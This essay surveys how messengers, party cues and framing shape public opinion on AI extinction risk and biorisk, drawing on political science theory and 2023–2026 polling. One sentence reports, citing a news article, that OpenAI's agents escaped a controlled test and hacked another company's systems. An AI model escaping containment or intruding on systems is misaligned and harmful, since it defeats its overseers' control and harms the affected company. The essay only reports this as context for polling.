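# How Messengers and Framing Shape Public Opinion on Existential Risks

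## How people form opinions on causes they know little about

An existential risk is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Organised campaigners now want governments to act on two such dangers, artificial intelligence that escapes human control and engineered pandemics. How the public responds to them may depend on the messenger, meaning the person, organisation or group that an audience believes a message comes from, and on the frame, meaning the aspect of an issue that a message emphasises, such as extinction, jobs or child safety. Political scientists have studied both influences for decades, but mostly in the United States and on older subjects such as taxes, war and abortion, so much of what we can say about existential risks is inferred from that research.

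People who campaign on AI risk want governments to test powerful models, set binding safety rules or slow development. By the autumn of 2026, the cause had reached national politics in the United States. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Donald Trump resisted one because he feared it would give China an advantage. Few Americans thought that either major party would handle AI better than the other.

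Biorisk is the danger of catastrophic disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Campaigners want stricter safety rules in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, checks on who orders synthetic DNA, and early-warning systems for new outbreaks. Almost everyone remembers Covid-19, but no one has experienced a pandemic caused by a deliberately designed pathogen.

### Answers made up on the spot

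People also have little direct experience of the AI risks that worry campaigners. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 48% of American adults had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Pew also found that about half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. But using a chatbot for a task such as planning a holiday teaches people little about whether later AI systems could escape human control.

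People answer pollsters' questions even about causes they know little about. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A percentage like this combines settled convictions with guesses made on the spot, and nobody can tell from the total how many of each it includes.

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, a 1964 paper by the political scientist Philip Converse, is the classic attempt to separate real opinions from arbitrary answers. It used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated that the figure for members of Congress would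 have been 90%.

People's answers from the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers from the second did. Gradual changes of mind cannot explain this, because they would make a four-year-old answer a worse guide than a two-year-old one. Converse concluded that the public splits into a hard core whose opinions never move and a remainder who answer at random, and called this the "black and white" model. If a share *s* never moves and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who repeat their side is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. When thirteen in twenty people repeat their side, *s* is 0.3, which means three in ten have a real opinion.

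Political scientists use the term "nonattitudes" for the random answers of people who have no opinion on the matter but politely pick an option. Converse's model fitted almost perfectly on one abstract question, whether government or private business should run things like housing and electric power. It fitted less well on other questions, and Converse attributed this to a small third group who had truly changed their minds.

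Converse found that people who had volunteered a concern about an issue gave much steadier answers on it, so he saw the public as a patchwork of "issue publics", each attentive to its own subject. He also found that party loyalty was far more stable than any policy view. Someone with a firm feeling about a party but no firm view on a policy needs only a small piece of information to connect the two. Converse's example was "The Democratic candidate is Catholic", which reached almost the whole population unusually quickly in the 1960 election. A politician's name attached to an AI bill is the same kind of information.

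Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, re-examined interviews from the same years and rejected Converse's conclusion that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that a real attitude can produce varying answers. Other scholars attributed the changing answers to vague questions. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, agreed that answers were unstable, since only 45 to 55 per cent of people in their own data repeated an answer after six months. They argued that most people hold several conflicting "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other, and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment.

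Zaller and Feldman's best illustration is a Cold War experiment. When Americans were asked directly, 37% said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, because the earlier question had brought fairness to mind. Zaller and Feldman add that such effects occur among sophisticated respondents as well as inattentive ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people without opinions can be swayed.

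A messenger who shifts people's answers about existential risk has changed very little if most of those answers are nonattitudes, but if most people are ambivalent, the messenger has changed which of their own reasons they consider. A person can easily find chatbots useful, dislike technology companies and fear a machine that nobody controls, and such a person seems more likely to be ambivalent than to have no opinion.

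### Receive, accept, sample

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) developed these ideas into a general account of how political messages become survey answers. *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, gives the four axioms of Zaller's account and the order in which they operate. As a hypothetical example, a senator says on television that AI laboratories need a government licence.

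The first step is reception. The more attention people pay to an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand a message about it. Many viewers will never hear of the senator's proposal.

People who hear an argument then accept or reject it. They resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they have enough context to notice the clash. When a senator calls for licensing AI laboratories, a viewer who knows and dislikes the senator's party can reject the argument on that ground. A viewer who hears only that "experts want licences for AI laboratories" lacks that reason to object and will generally accept the argument. Naming the messenger supplies the missing context, so it can turn people against a proposal they would otherwise have accepted.

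People remember considerations they have accepted. When a pollster calls, they average over whichever ones come to mind rather than searching through all of them, and recent thoughts come to mind most easily. Framing has much of its effect at this last step, because a question that opens with job losses will bring different considerations to mind than one that opens with extinction.

Once parties have taken positions, the best-informed citizens divide the most, because they receive more messages and are better at recognizing which ones come from the other side. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) uses the federal deficit as an example. Democrats were more likely to call it an important problem in 2007, under a Republican president, and Republicans were more likely to do so in 2011, under a Democratic one. The split was widest among the well informed both times. Vietnam gives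 stronger evidence because survey answers there reflect the timing of the messages. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals moved towards supporting the war, following the prominent mainstream message, while highly informed liberals moved against it, having picked up a less prominent antiwar message that the others had missed.

Zaller's 2012 essay is mostly a list of what the theory had left out. Leaders have trouble changing some opinions. On abortion, some attentive voters switched parties rather than change their minds. Politicians also consider what voters will later punish when they choose their positions, so voters influence leaders too. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters who adopt their party's position give it little weight when they choose a candidate. Zaller wondered whether such opinions were "just lip service to party norms". A messenger might therefore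 greatly change poll results on AI regulation without changing how anyone votes.

### Shortcut or loyalty

A cue is information about who supports or opposes something, which people use as a shortcut to an opinion. Researchers disagree about why people follow cues. Some see it as a sensible use of information, since voters who trust a party because it usually wants what they want can treat its support for a policy as evidence that they would like the policy. Others see it as group loyalty, where people hold the group's positions as part of belonging and find reasons for them afterwards.

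People may follow a trusted figure because they treat the figure as a source of information or because they are loyal to the group the figure represents. In principle, these two motives lead to different reactions when the figure takes an unexpected side. Suppose a senator who has spent a career opposing regulation calls for AI licences. Followers who treat the senator as a source of information should ask what explains the change. If they see no selfish motive, the endorsement could persuade them more than usual, since the senator presumably had a strong reason to break a habit. If they suspect a donor's influence, it should persuade them less. Loyal followers should go along either way and find justifications later, so long as the senator still represents the group. If the rest of the party disowns the senator, loyalty should draw them back towards the party.

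Researchers can therefore conclude little from whether followers changed their views unless they also vary what people know about the motive. Robison (2021), in *Partisan influence in suspicious times*, did this with American partisans in three main experiments (1,013, 1,582 and 2,460 people) and a fourth. Everyone read about a proposal to privatise air traffic control or change taxes. Some learned that their own party backed it, and some of those also read that lobbyists or donors had influenced the party. On average, reading about this influence significantly reduced how much people followed their party, although the results of the fourth experiment were notably different. In the second and third experiments, the effect appeared whether the party had taken its usual side or the opposite one, and in the third it also appeared when the donors were the party's traditional allies.

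Robison's results fit a third idea better than either of these readings, that people are "wary cooperators" who go along with their group while watching for leaders who serve themselves. His respondents still believed that their party had the better arguments. Loyal partisans should have dismissed the insinuation, and partisans who used the party as a source of information should have been reassured when it took its usual side or listened to its usual allies.

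Other tests have also given mixed results. If cues make up for a lack of mental effort, people with the fewest cognitive resources should rely on them most. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2020), in *Understanding partisan cue receptivity*, found no support for that prediction, and mixed support for the rival prediction that cues most influence people who identify strongly with a party and have high cognitive resources. Loyalty may explain part of this pattern, but a lack of information also seems to matter. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments and found that giving people information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder does not. Together, the two papers suggest that people often use cues to make up for missing facts, and seldom to make up for missing effort.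 Chong and Mullinix (2019) likewise found party influence strongest where policies are unfamiliar or ideologically ambiguous, which describes AI licensing and DNA screening fairly well.

Party loyalty still matters when something prompts it. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) summarise several earlier experiments on people in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. In one, participants who expected to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more. In another, participants moved towards their party's stance only when the text described the parties as polarised. Naming a single politician may be quite a different treatment from describing open conflict between parties.

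A disliked endorsement doesn't necessarily stop people from being persuaded by arguments, either. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* describes an experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages, in which some Americans also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. Learning the leader's view changed people's opinions, often more than the message did, but the message was just as persuasive as when they weren't told the leader's view.

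People may also not notice an unexpected endorsement. Dancey and Sheagley (2013), in *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, checked what Americans knew about their senators' positions on seven prominent votes. Politically interested people were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with the party, but also the most likely to be wrong when the senator broke with it. They had presumably inferred the senator's position from the party.

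### Credibility, and the difference between a frame and a messenger

Credibility depends on at least three things: whether listeners believe the speaker knows the subject (expertise), whether they believe the speaker will report it honestly (trustworthiness), and whether they feel the speaker is one of them (shared identity). A messenger can have one without the others. Listeners are likely to see the head of an AI company who warns about AI as an expert, but they may disagree about whether to trust the warning, which could be an admission against the company's interest or an advertisement for a powerful product.

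Robison's lobbying paragraphs attacked trustworthiness but not identity. By contrast, Ozer (2020), in *Well, you're the expert*, argues that signals of a source's expertise help to reduce partisan bias. Shared identity and trust are harder to separate because, as Azrout and de Vreese argue in *The moderating role of identification and campaign exposure in party cueing effects*, identifying with a party is part of what makes it a credible source. The influence of party labels also varies by country. In a 2007 Canadian experiment, Merolla, Stephenson and Zechmeister found that party labels generally did little to help people form an opinion, and that people with little trust in the parties became less certain when they saw a label.

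Changing the frame means having the same speaker give a different reason, while changing the messenger means having a different speaker say the same words. Researchers who vary the text and the speaker independently can measure each effect separately, but outside experiments the two change together. For example, a union leader who warns about AI will make people think of jobs, even if the speech is about extinction. The usual baseline in these experiments is a neutral description that names no person, party or movement and uses no loaded label.

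### The partisan gap

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how two parties' supporters answer the same question. In a hypothetical example, two parties have equal numbers of supporters. A pollster asks half of each party's supporters about an AI safety law in neutral terms, and asks the other half about the same law but names a well-known backer.

| Invented example | Neutral presentation | Backer named | Change |
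|---|---|---|---|
| Support in Party A | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| Support in Party B | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Partisan gap | 10 points | 29 points | +19 |
| Average support | 65% | 59.5% | −5.5 |

Attraction is the 4-point rise in support among Party A's supporters, who like the backer. Backlash is movement away from a position because a disliked messenger supports it, and here it is the 15-point fall in support among Party B's supporters. Polarisation is the growth of the gap between the parties, which here is 19 points, the sum of attraction and backlash. Average support falls by 5.5 points, half the difference between backlash and attraction.

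Neither polarisation nor average support can be inferred from the other, because the gap between the parties grows by the sum of one party's gain and the other's loss, while average support depends on the difference between them. If the movements were swapped, so that Party A gained 15 points and Party B lost 4, the gap would still widen to 29 points, but average support would rise to 70.5%. If both parties lost 10 points, the law would become less popular without widening the gap. A cause can therefore gain support overall even when a famous backer polarises the issue.

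Averages can also hide the loss of a majority within one party, which a legislator would notice first. The law has majority support in both parties in the neutral version, but it loses its majority in Party B when the backer is named. A fall in support also doesn't always mean a rise in opposition, since some of those 15 points may have gone to "don't know".

Readers of such tables tend to underestimate how much sample size matters. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for the change in the gap between the parties and about 6 points for the change within either party. The polarisation and the backlash would be clear at that sample size, but the 4-point attraction could be due to chance.

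The actual partisan gap in opinion on AI depends heavily on the question asked. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. A few weeks later, Ortutay and Sanders described concern about the speed of development as bipartisan. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that political ideology did not shape support for regulating AI across seven countries. YouGov's gap also comes from a single poll, so it cannot show on its own that opinion has become more polarised or that any messenger caused the gap.

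### What each kind of evidence can establish

Polls show how many people give a particular answer to a particular wording at a particular time, and repeating the same wording shows trends. They are poor evidence of what causes opinions. Zaller concedes this about his own argument, since informed partisans who agree with their leaders may have copied them or may have reasoned their way to the same position from shared values. A gap between the parties can also grow because people change parties while keeping their views on the issue, as with abortion. Only a panel, which interviews the same people again, can show whether people changed their party or their views.

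A survey experiment gives randomly chosen respondents different texts, so differences in their answers can be attributed to the text. No other method isolates the effect of a frame or messenger as cleanly, but the conditions are artificial. Everyone reads the message, whereas most real messages are never taken in, and most experiments measure opinions minutes later, before respondents hear any opposing message. If respondents already know where a famous person stands, adding the name to a text will also understate that person's influence, because the answers of the group that doesn't see the name already reflect it.

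Natural experiments use a real event that affects some groups more than others to estimate a causal effect without random assignment. If an endorsement reaches one region months before another, researchers can compare how opinion changed in each. This measures the effect of real exposure and can cover months or years. The comparison assumes that opinion in the two regions would otherwise have changed in the same way, which researchers can make plausible but cannot prove. A public figure's announcement also often comes in the same week as other news, and the effects of the two may be hard to separate.

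Case histories follow one cause over years, as historians have done with climate change in the United States. They can establish who moved first, and sometimes why. For example, Zaller cites a private remark to a journalist as evidence that President Kennedy feared losing re-election if Vietnam fell to the communists, though polls at the time didn't show that the public felt so strongly. But a history has no control group, and people mostly write histories of causes that became partisan. Causes that gained a controversial champion without becoming partisan leave less to write about, so a reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate the risk that such a champion poses.

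## Polls on AI risk that name no messenger

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. The question named no politician, company or movement, so the combined 46% is a useful baseline.

Two months later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others and funds much of the work on AI risk), tested a more demanding sentence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, had just published it as an open statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities reported that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed.

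Anyone who agrees with that sentence accepts both that AI could cause extinction and that the danger belongs in the same class as nuclear war. A person who doubts only the comparison may still answer "disagree". To find out how often this happened, Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to 1,101 new respondents, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

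The most common reason, in 36% of those comments, was that other problems mattered more. Respondents often mentioned climate change, and one wrote "It's not nuclear war bad". Only 23% of the comments, or about 7% of everyone in the survey, denied that AI would cause extinction. Another 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought that humans would always control AI (9%), pointed to its benefits (9%) or thought it could not cause harm (5%). Younger opponents were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43% to 28%), though Rethink Priorities found this while exploring the data and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

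These percentages are rough because Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and did not weight the sample to match the population. People also often invent reasons for an opinion after they have formed it, so answering their stated objection may not change their mind. Some of the reasons are now dated. One respondent in 2023 wasn't worried because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026). That makes it harder to believe that AI is not yet a threat, but it may not have changed the opinion of someone who cares more about climate change.

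### Has concern about extinction grown?

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of respondents were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned about future AI systems that could potentially threaten human survival. Three years earlier, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Some of the 27-point difference must come from the wording rather than from growing fear of extinction, because it takes much less to be concerned about a potential threat than about AI causing human extinction.

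Two other polls from the same weeks had figures about ten points lower than Quinnipiac's. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reported that 62% of registered voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI might escape control and endanger humanity's future.

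The best evidence of change comes from YouGov, which returned to the subject of its 2023 question. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the previous section's terms, these two endpoints show polarisation without backlash, although conservative concern may have risen and fallen again in between.

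People who answer a neutrally worded question may also have heard from messengers beforehand. Lange reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. In September 2026, the same month, a researcher at Anthropic, one of those companies, publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Many people who answered a neutral question that month had therefore just heard from a messenger, so the 2023 polls are a better guide to opinion before the public argument began.

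### Two parties passing each other

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned. Earlier figures suggest that this tie was temporary, occurring as the parties' trends crossed, rather than a sign that AI is a nonpartisan issue. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but their figure fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. The Democratic figure rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

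A similar swap appears in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence barely changed, so the swap is visible only when the results are split by party. Travis M., writing for Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI in American data from October 2025. That is roughly what one would expect close to the time when the two parties' confidence levels crossed.

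The reason the parties swapped is less clear. The presidency changed hands between the two Rutgers surveys, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party. Anderson and Bishop report a March 2025 Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The gap reversed when Pew asked the same people about the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted.

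### The gap depends on the question

There are enough polls from 2026 to compare the partisan gap across questions. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers interviews with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of development in a poll for the *Economist* that ended on 1 June. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. The AP-NORC poll, reported by Ortutay and Sanders, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. The newest figures come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

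| What respondents endorsed | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025, in Anderson and Bishop | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
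| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| A guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, in Cawley | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| No building until AI is controllable | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, in Cawley | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026, in Ortutay and Sanders | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, in 商傳媒 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
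| More regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |

Every row about how much the government regulates has a gap of 13 points or more. Most Republicans want more regulation in all of these rows, but the word probably reminds them of their party's long record of opposing regulation in general, and the party has no such record on off switches.

The two rows on speed are harder to explain. Overall opinion hardly moved during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure of 63% for February, and AP-NORC's figure for September was 64%. Yet the partisan gap was 5 points in YouGov's poll and about 25 in AP-NORC's, mostly because the Republican figure was much lower in the latter. Differences in the pollsters' panels and answer options may account for part of this. Republicans may also have changed their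 minds between the two polls; by the time of the second, their president had come out against a slowdown. Two polls by two organisations can't separate these explanations.

### What people would give up

AP-NORC asked adults separately how important each of several goals should be for the government. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The parties differed more on goals like these last two. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and foreign competition, and Democrats put more on the environment.

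A question about a single goal hides disagreement about which goals matter more. Suppose a hundred people all call human control very important, and sixty of them also call it very important to stay ahead of China. All hundred support control when asked about it alone. If they are asked whether they would accept falling behind China to get it, the sixty have to decide which goal they care about more, and the hundred may split in half even though nobody has changed their mind. Zaller's account of survey answers leads to the same prediction, because a broad question about safety mostly brings to mind reasons in favour, while a question that mentions China supplies a reason against.

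In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Goddard reports that they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead over China and other countries.

Other pollsters mentioned a drawback of caution and still found large majorities in favor of it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Lange reports that 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the United States than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought the opposite. In December, Balara (2025) reported in *Fox News Poll* that eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach and two in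 ten wanted rapid progress in order to stay ahead of countries like China.

A trade-off doesn't automatically end the consensus, most likely because these questions let people choose safety without conceding the race. A person can rank safe development above staying ahead and still expect the United States to stay ahead. Quinnipiac's respondents accepted slower development, but the poll didn't tell them that a rival would overtake the United States as a result. Politico's respondents had to consider accepting that outcome. This difference matters more to a campaigner than the headline majorities, because opponents of AI regulation will present the trade-off as Politico did.

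Opinion about the race with China may also be unusually easy to change. When Annenberg asked how AI was likely to affect thirteen areas of life, 30% answered "not sure" about competition with China, the most for any area, compared with 7% for jobs. People with no firm view of how AI will affect the race should be easier to persuade that a slowdown would lose it, or that it wouldn't.

### Economic beliefs and party

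Partisan divisions over AI may already be deepest on jobs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, who surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and employment, and whether it would help workers do their jobs or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four groups.

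One group expects AI to assist workers and bring consumers cheaper and better products. The group at the other extreme expects companies to replace workers to save money and consumers to end up worse off. These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Those who saw a threat preferred measures that delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some kinds of automation, while optimists preferred retraining and help for workers who change industries. Borwein and colleagues also found that these beliefs aligned with existing party preferences and warned that politicians could easily exploit the division.

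This is compatible with AP-NORC's finding that most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to protect workers. They can share that goal and still disagree about whether to restrict the technology or retrain the people it displaces. Borwein and colleagues measured opinion only once, so they can't tell whether people took their beliefs from a party or already had them. They also asked about the economy, not extinction. Their study is a reason to expect that a campaigner who warns about jobs will meet partisan disagreement sooner than one who warns about loss of control, but it didn't test this.

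### Is the agreement cheap?

It is easy to tell a pollster that you worry about the end of the world, and some people will agree that almost anything is a danger. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. Since a quarter gave this answer even for an alien invasion, part of the 44% for AI probably reflects equally casual answers. Still, most people distinguished between the dangers, as only 10% were concerned about all nine and 17% about none.

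Frequent users of AI tools were also more likely to worry about AI ending humanity than people who never used them (63% versus 37%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if the worry came mainly from ignorance of the technology.

Annenberg's survey allows a second check because 1,241 people answered both rounds, about four months apart. In Converse's black-and-white model, the correlation between two rounds of answers to an evenly divided question equals the share of people with fixed opinions. That correlation was 0.3 for a typical question. Annenberg's question about whether AI would be good or bad for the United States over the next ten years had a correlation of 0.64. Even a factual question, how often people used AI, had a correlation of only 0.66.

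The comparison makes AI opinion look somewhat more stable than it is, because Converse's interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's figure leaves out people who were unsure in either round. Annenberg's question was about AI's overall impact, and views on extinction may be less stable. Still, a figure of 0.64 would be unlikely if most people were making up their answers.

Direct questions about policy give more reason for doubt. Lange reports that when Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing down AI development would be good or bad, 55% said good and 13% said bad, which leaves about a third who were unsure or didn't answer. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to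 slow development rather than stop it.

### Low on the list, but rising

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Politicians have little reason to act on the views of a majority that would never choose a candidate based on AI, so low salience is a better objection to these polls than the claim that respondents' agreement is fake.

Navigator asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. Only 7% included AI in December 2025. The figure was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when AI was level with crime and taxes. That was the fastest growth of any issue Navigator tracked that year. But 61% picked inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare. Because each person had five choices, the 21% figure overstates how many people care most about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former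 OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that AI matters but isn't the main concern of most Americans and shouldn't be.

Extinction isn't people's main worry about AI either. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% feared losing control of it. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns, 44% chose "safety and security", but that option included scams and cyberattacks as well as AI threatening humanity, so it is impossible to tell how many had extinction in mind.

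Local and visible effects can move opinion faster. Between Annenberg's two rounds, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% overall, from 57% to 69% among Democrats, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The partisan gap narrowed slightly even as the subject became a campaign issue.

### Who wrote the question

A simple comparison with a university poll doesn't suggest that the AI Policy Institute's results are inflated, though advocacy groups have a motive to write questions that produce the answers they want. The institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails for AI, while Quinnipiac, a university pollster that doesn't campaign on the issue, found that 91% of Americans thought guardrails important. Polls from sponsors with opposite political leanings also broadly agree. Fox News found a large majority for caution,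 and the progressive Navigator found that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, the same figure as Reuters/Ipsos.

A sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions. None of the AI Policy Institute items that Cawley lists mentions a drawback, and most describe things that few people would refuse, such as an off switch. More than 80% of respondents in both parties endorsed the institute's item on not building AI until it is controllable, while 30% chose Quinnipiac's option of stopping until someone can evaluate safety. The two proposals differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from the format. A person who would be content with a slowdown can agree with a statement in favour of stopping if there is no milder option. Both figures are accurate, but a campaigner who quotes only the first will overstate support for a halt.

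The choice of noun may matter too. The partisan gap on "guardrails" was 5 points in the AI Policy Institute's survey, and the gaps on "regulation" in the table run from 13 to 24 points. Since the surveys also differ in sample and date, only an experiment that varies the word alone could confirm that it explains the difference.

### Outside the United States

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research up to early 2025 and warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask. They focused on North America and Europe, especially the United States and Britain. The British and American publics may be more concerned than optimistic about AI's effects, though surveys vary and many people express both feelings. Support for regulation was widespread, while trust in technology companies and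 governments to manage AI well was low to moderate.

People in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States or Britain, so American levels of worry are a poor guide to opinion there. The absence of a party divide may apply more widely, since the seven-country study in the previous section found no effect of ideology on support for regulation. Canada is a partial exception, because Borwein and colleagues found that economic beliefs lined up with party preference in their combined American and Canadian sample. Dreksler and colleagues also criticized the lack of high-quality studies that track opinion over time and described the Global South as starkly underrepresented in AI surveys.

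## Experiments that change the words used for a cause

Polls with different wordings usually also differ in sample and date, so isolating the effect of the words requires an experiment. Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies on what people working on existential risks should call their work. The options included effective altruism, "global catastrophic risk reduction", single causes such as AI safety, and longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

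### Mild and stark descriptions

In Study 1, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and rated on a seven-point scale how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to each one. Every cause had a moderate description and a controversial one, and each person saw a random mix, so about 700 people rated each version. The moderate version for AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The controversial version described preventing threats from AI that could lead to human extinction.

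People generally liked the controversial versions less, but the size of the drop varied widely between causes. It was large for farmed animals, where the controversial version mentioned campaigning against eating animal products, and for digital sentience, the idea that future AI systems may be conscious and need protection. People liked pandemic preparedness no less, even though its controversial version mentioned man-made illnesses that could destroy humanity. Rethink Priorities suggests that Covid-19 may have made such statements sound less alarmist. If so, mentioning the end of humanity doesn't in itself put people off, and their reaction depends a lot on whether they have lived through something similar.

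The paired descriptions differ in more than one way, which limits what we can conclude about any single word. For AI, the moderate version lists research and regulation as methods and doesn't mention extinction, while the controversial version mentions extinction without saying how to prevent it. People could prefer the moderate version for either reason. Rethink Priorities said it would need to test many more versions to find out whether people dislike the word "extinction" or something else.

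None of the descriptions named a politician or a party, yet all eight causes tended to appeal most to Democrats and least to Republicans, with the widest gap on climate change. A partisan gap can therefore exist without a named messenger. The question may have contributed to the gap, since Republicans may be less keen on movements that ask for resources, whatever the cause. A researcher who attached a Democratic senator's name to AI safety, with no neutral version for comparison, could easily mistake this gap for an effect of the senator's name.

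### Why longtermism came last

In Study 2, Rethink Priorities split about 2,100 Americans into three groups. One group rated only the names of nine ideas, another rated only the descriptions, and the third saw both. People mostly rated names alone lower than descriptions, because more of them stayed neutral about a term they couldn't interpret. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving" were exceptions, probably because their meaning is easier to guess.

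Longtermism did badly in all three groups. It was also the item people most often picked as their least favourite and least often picked as their favourite. The name alone can't explain this, because the group that saw only the description didn't like it either. That description presented influencing the future, "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", as a key moral priority of our time.

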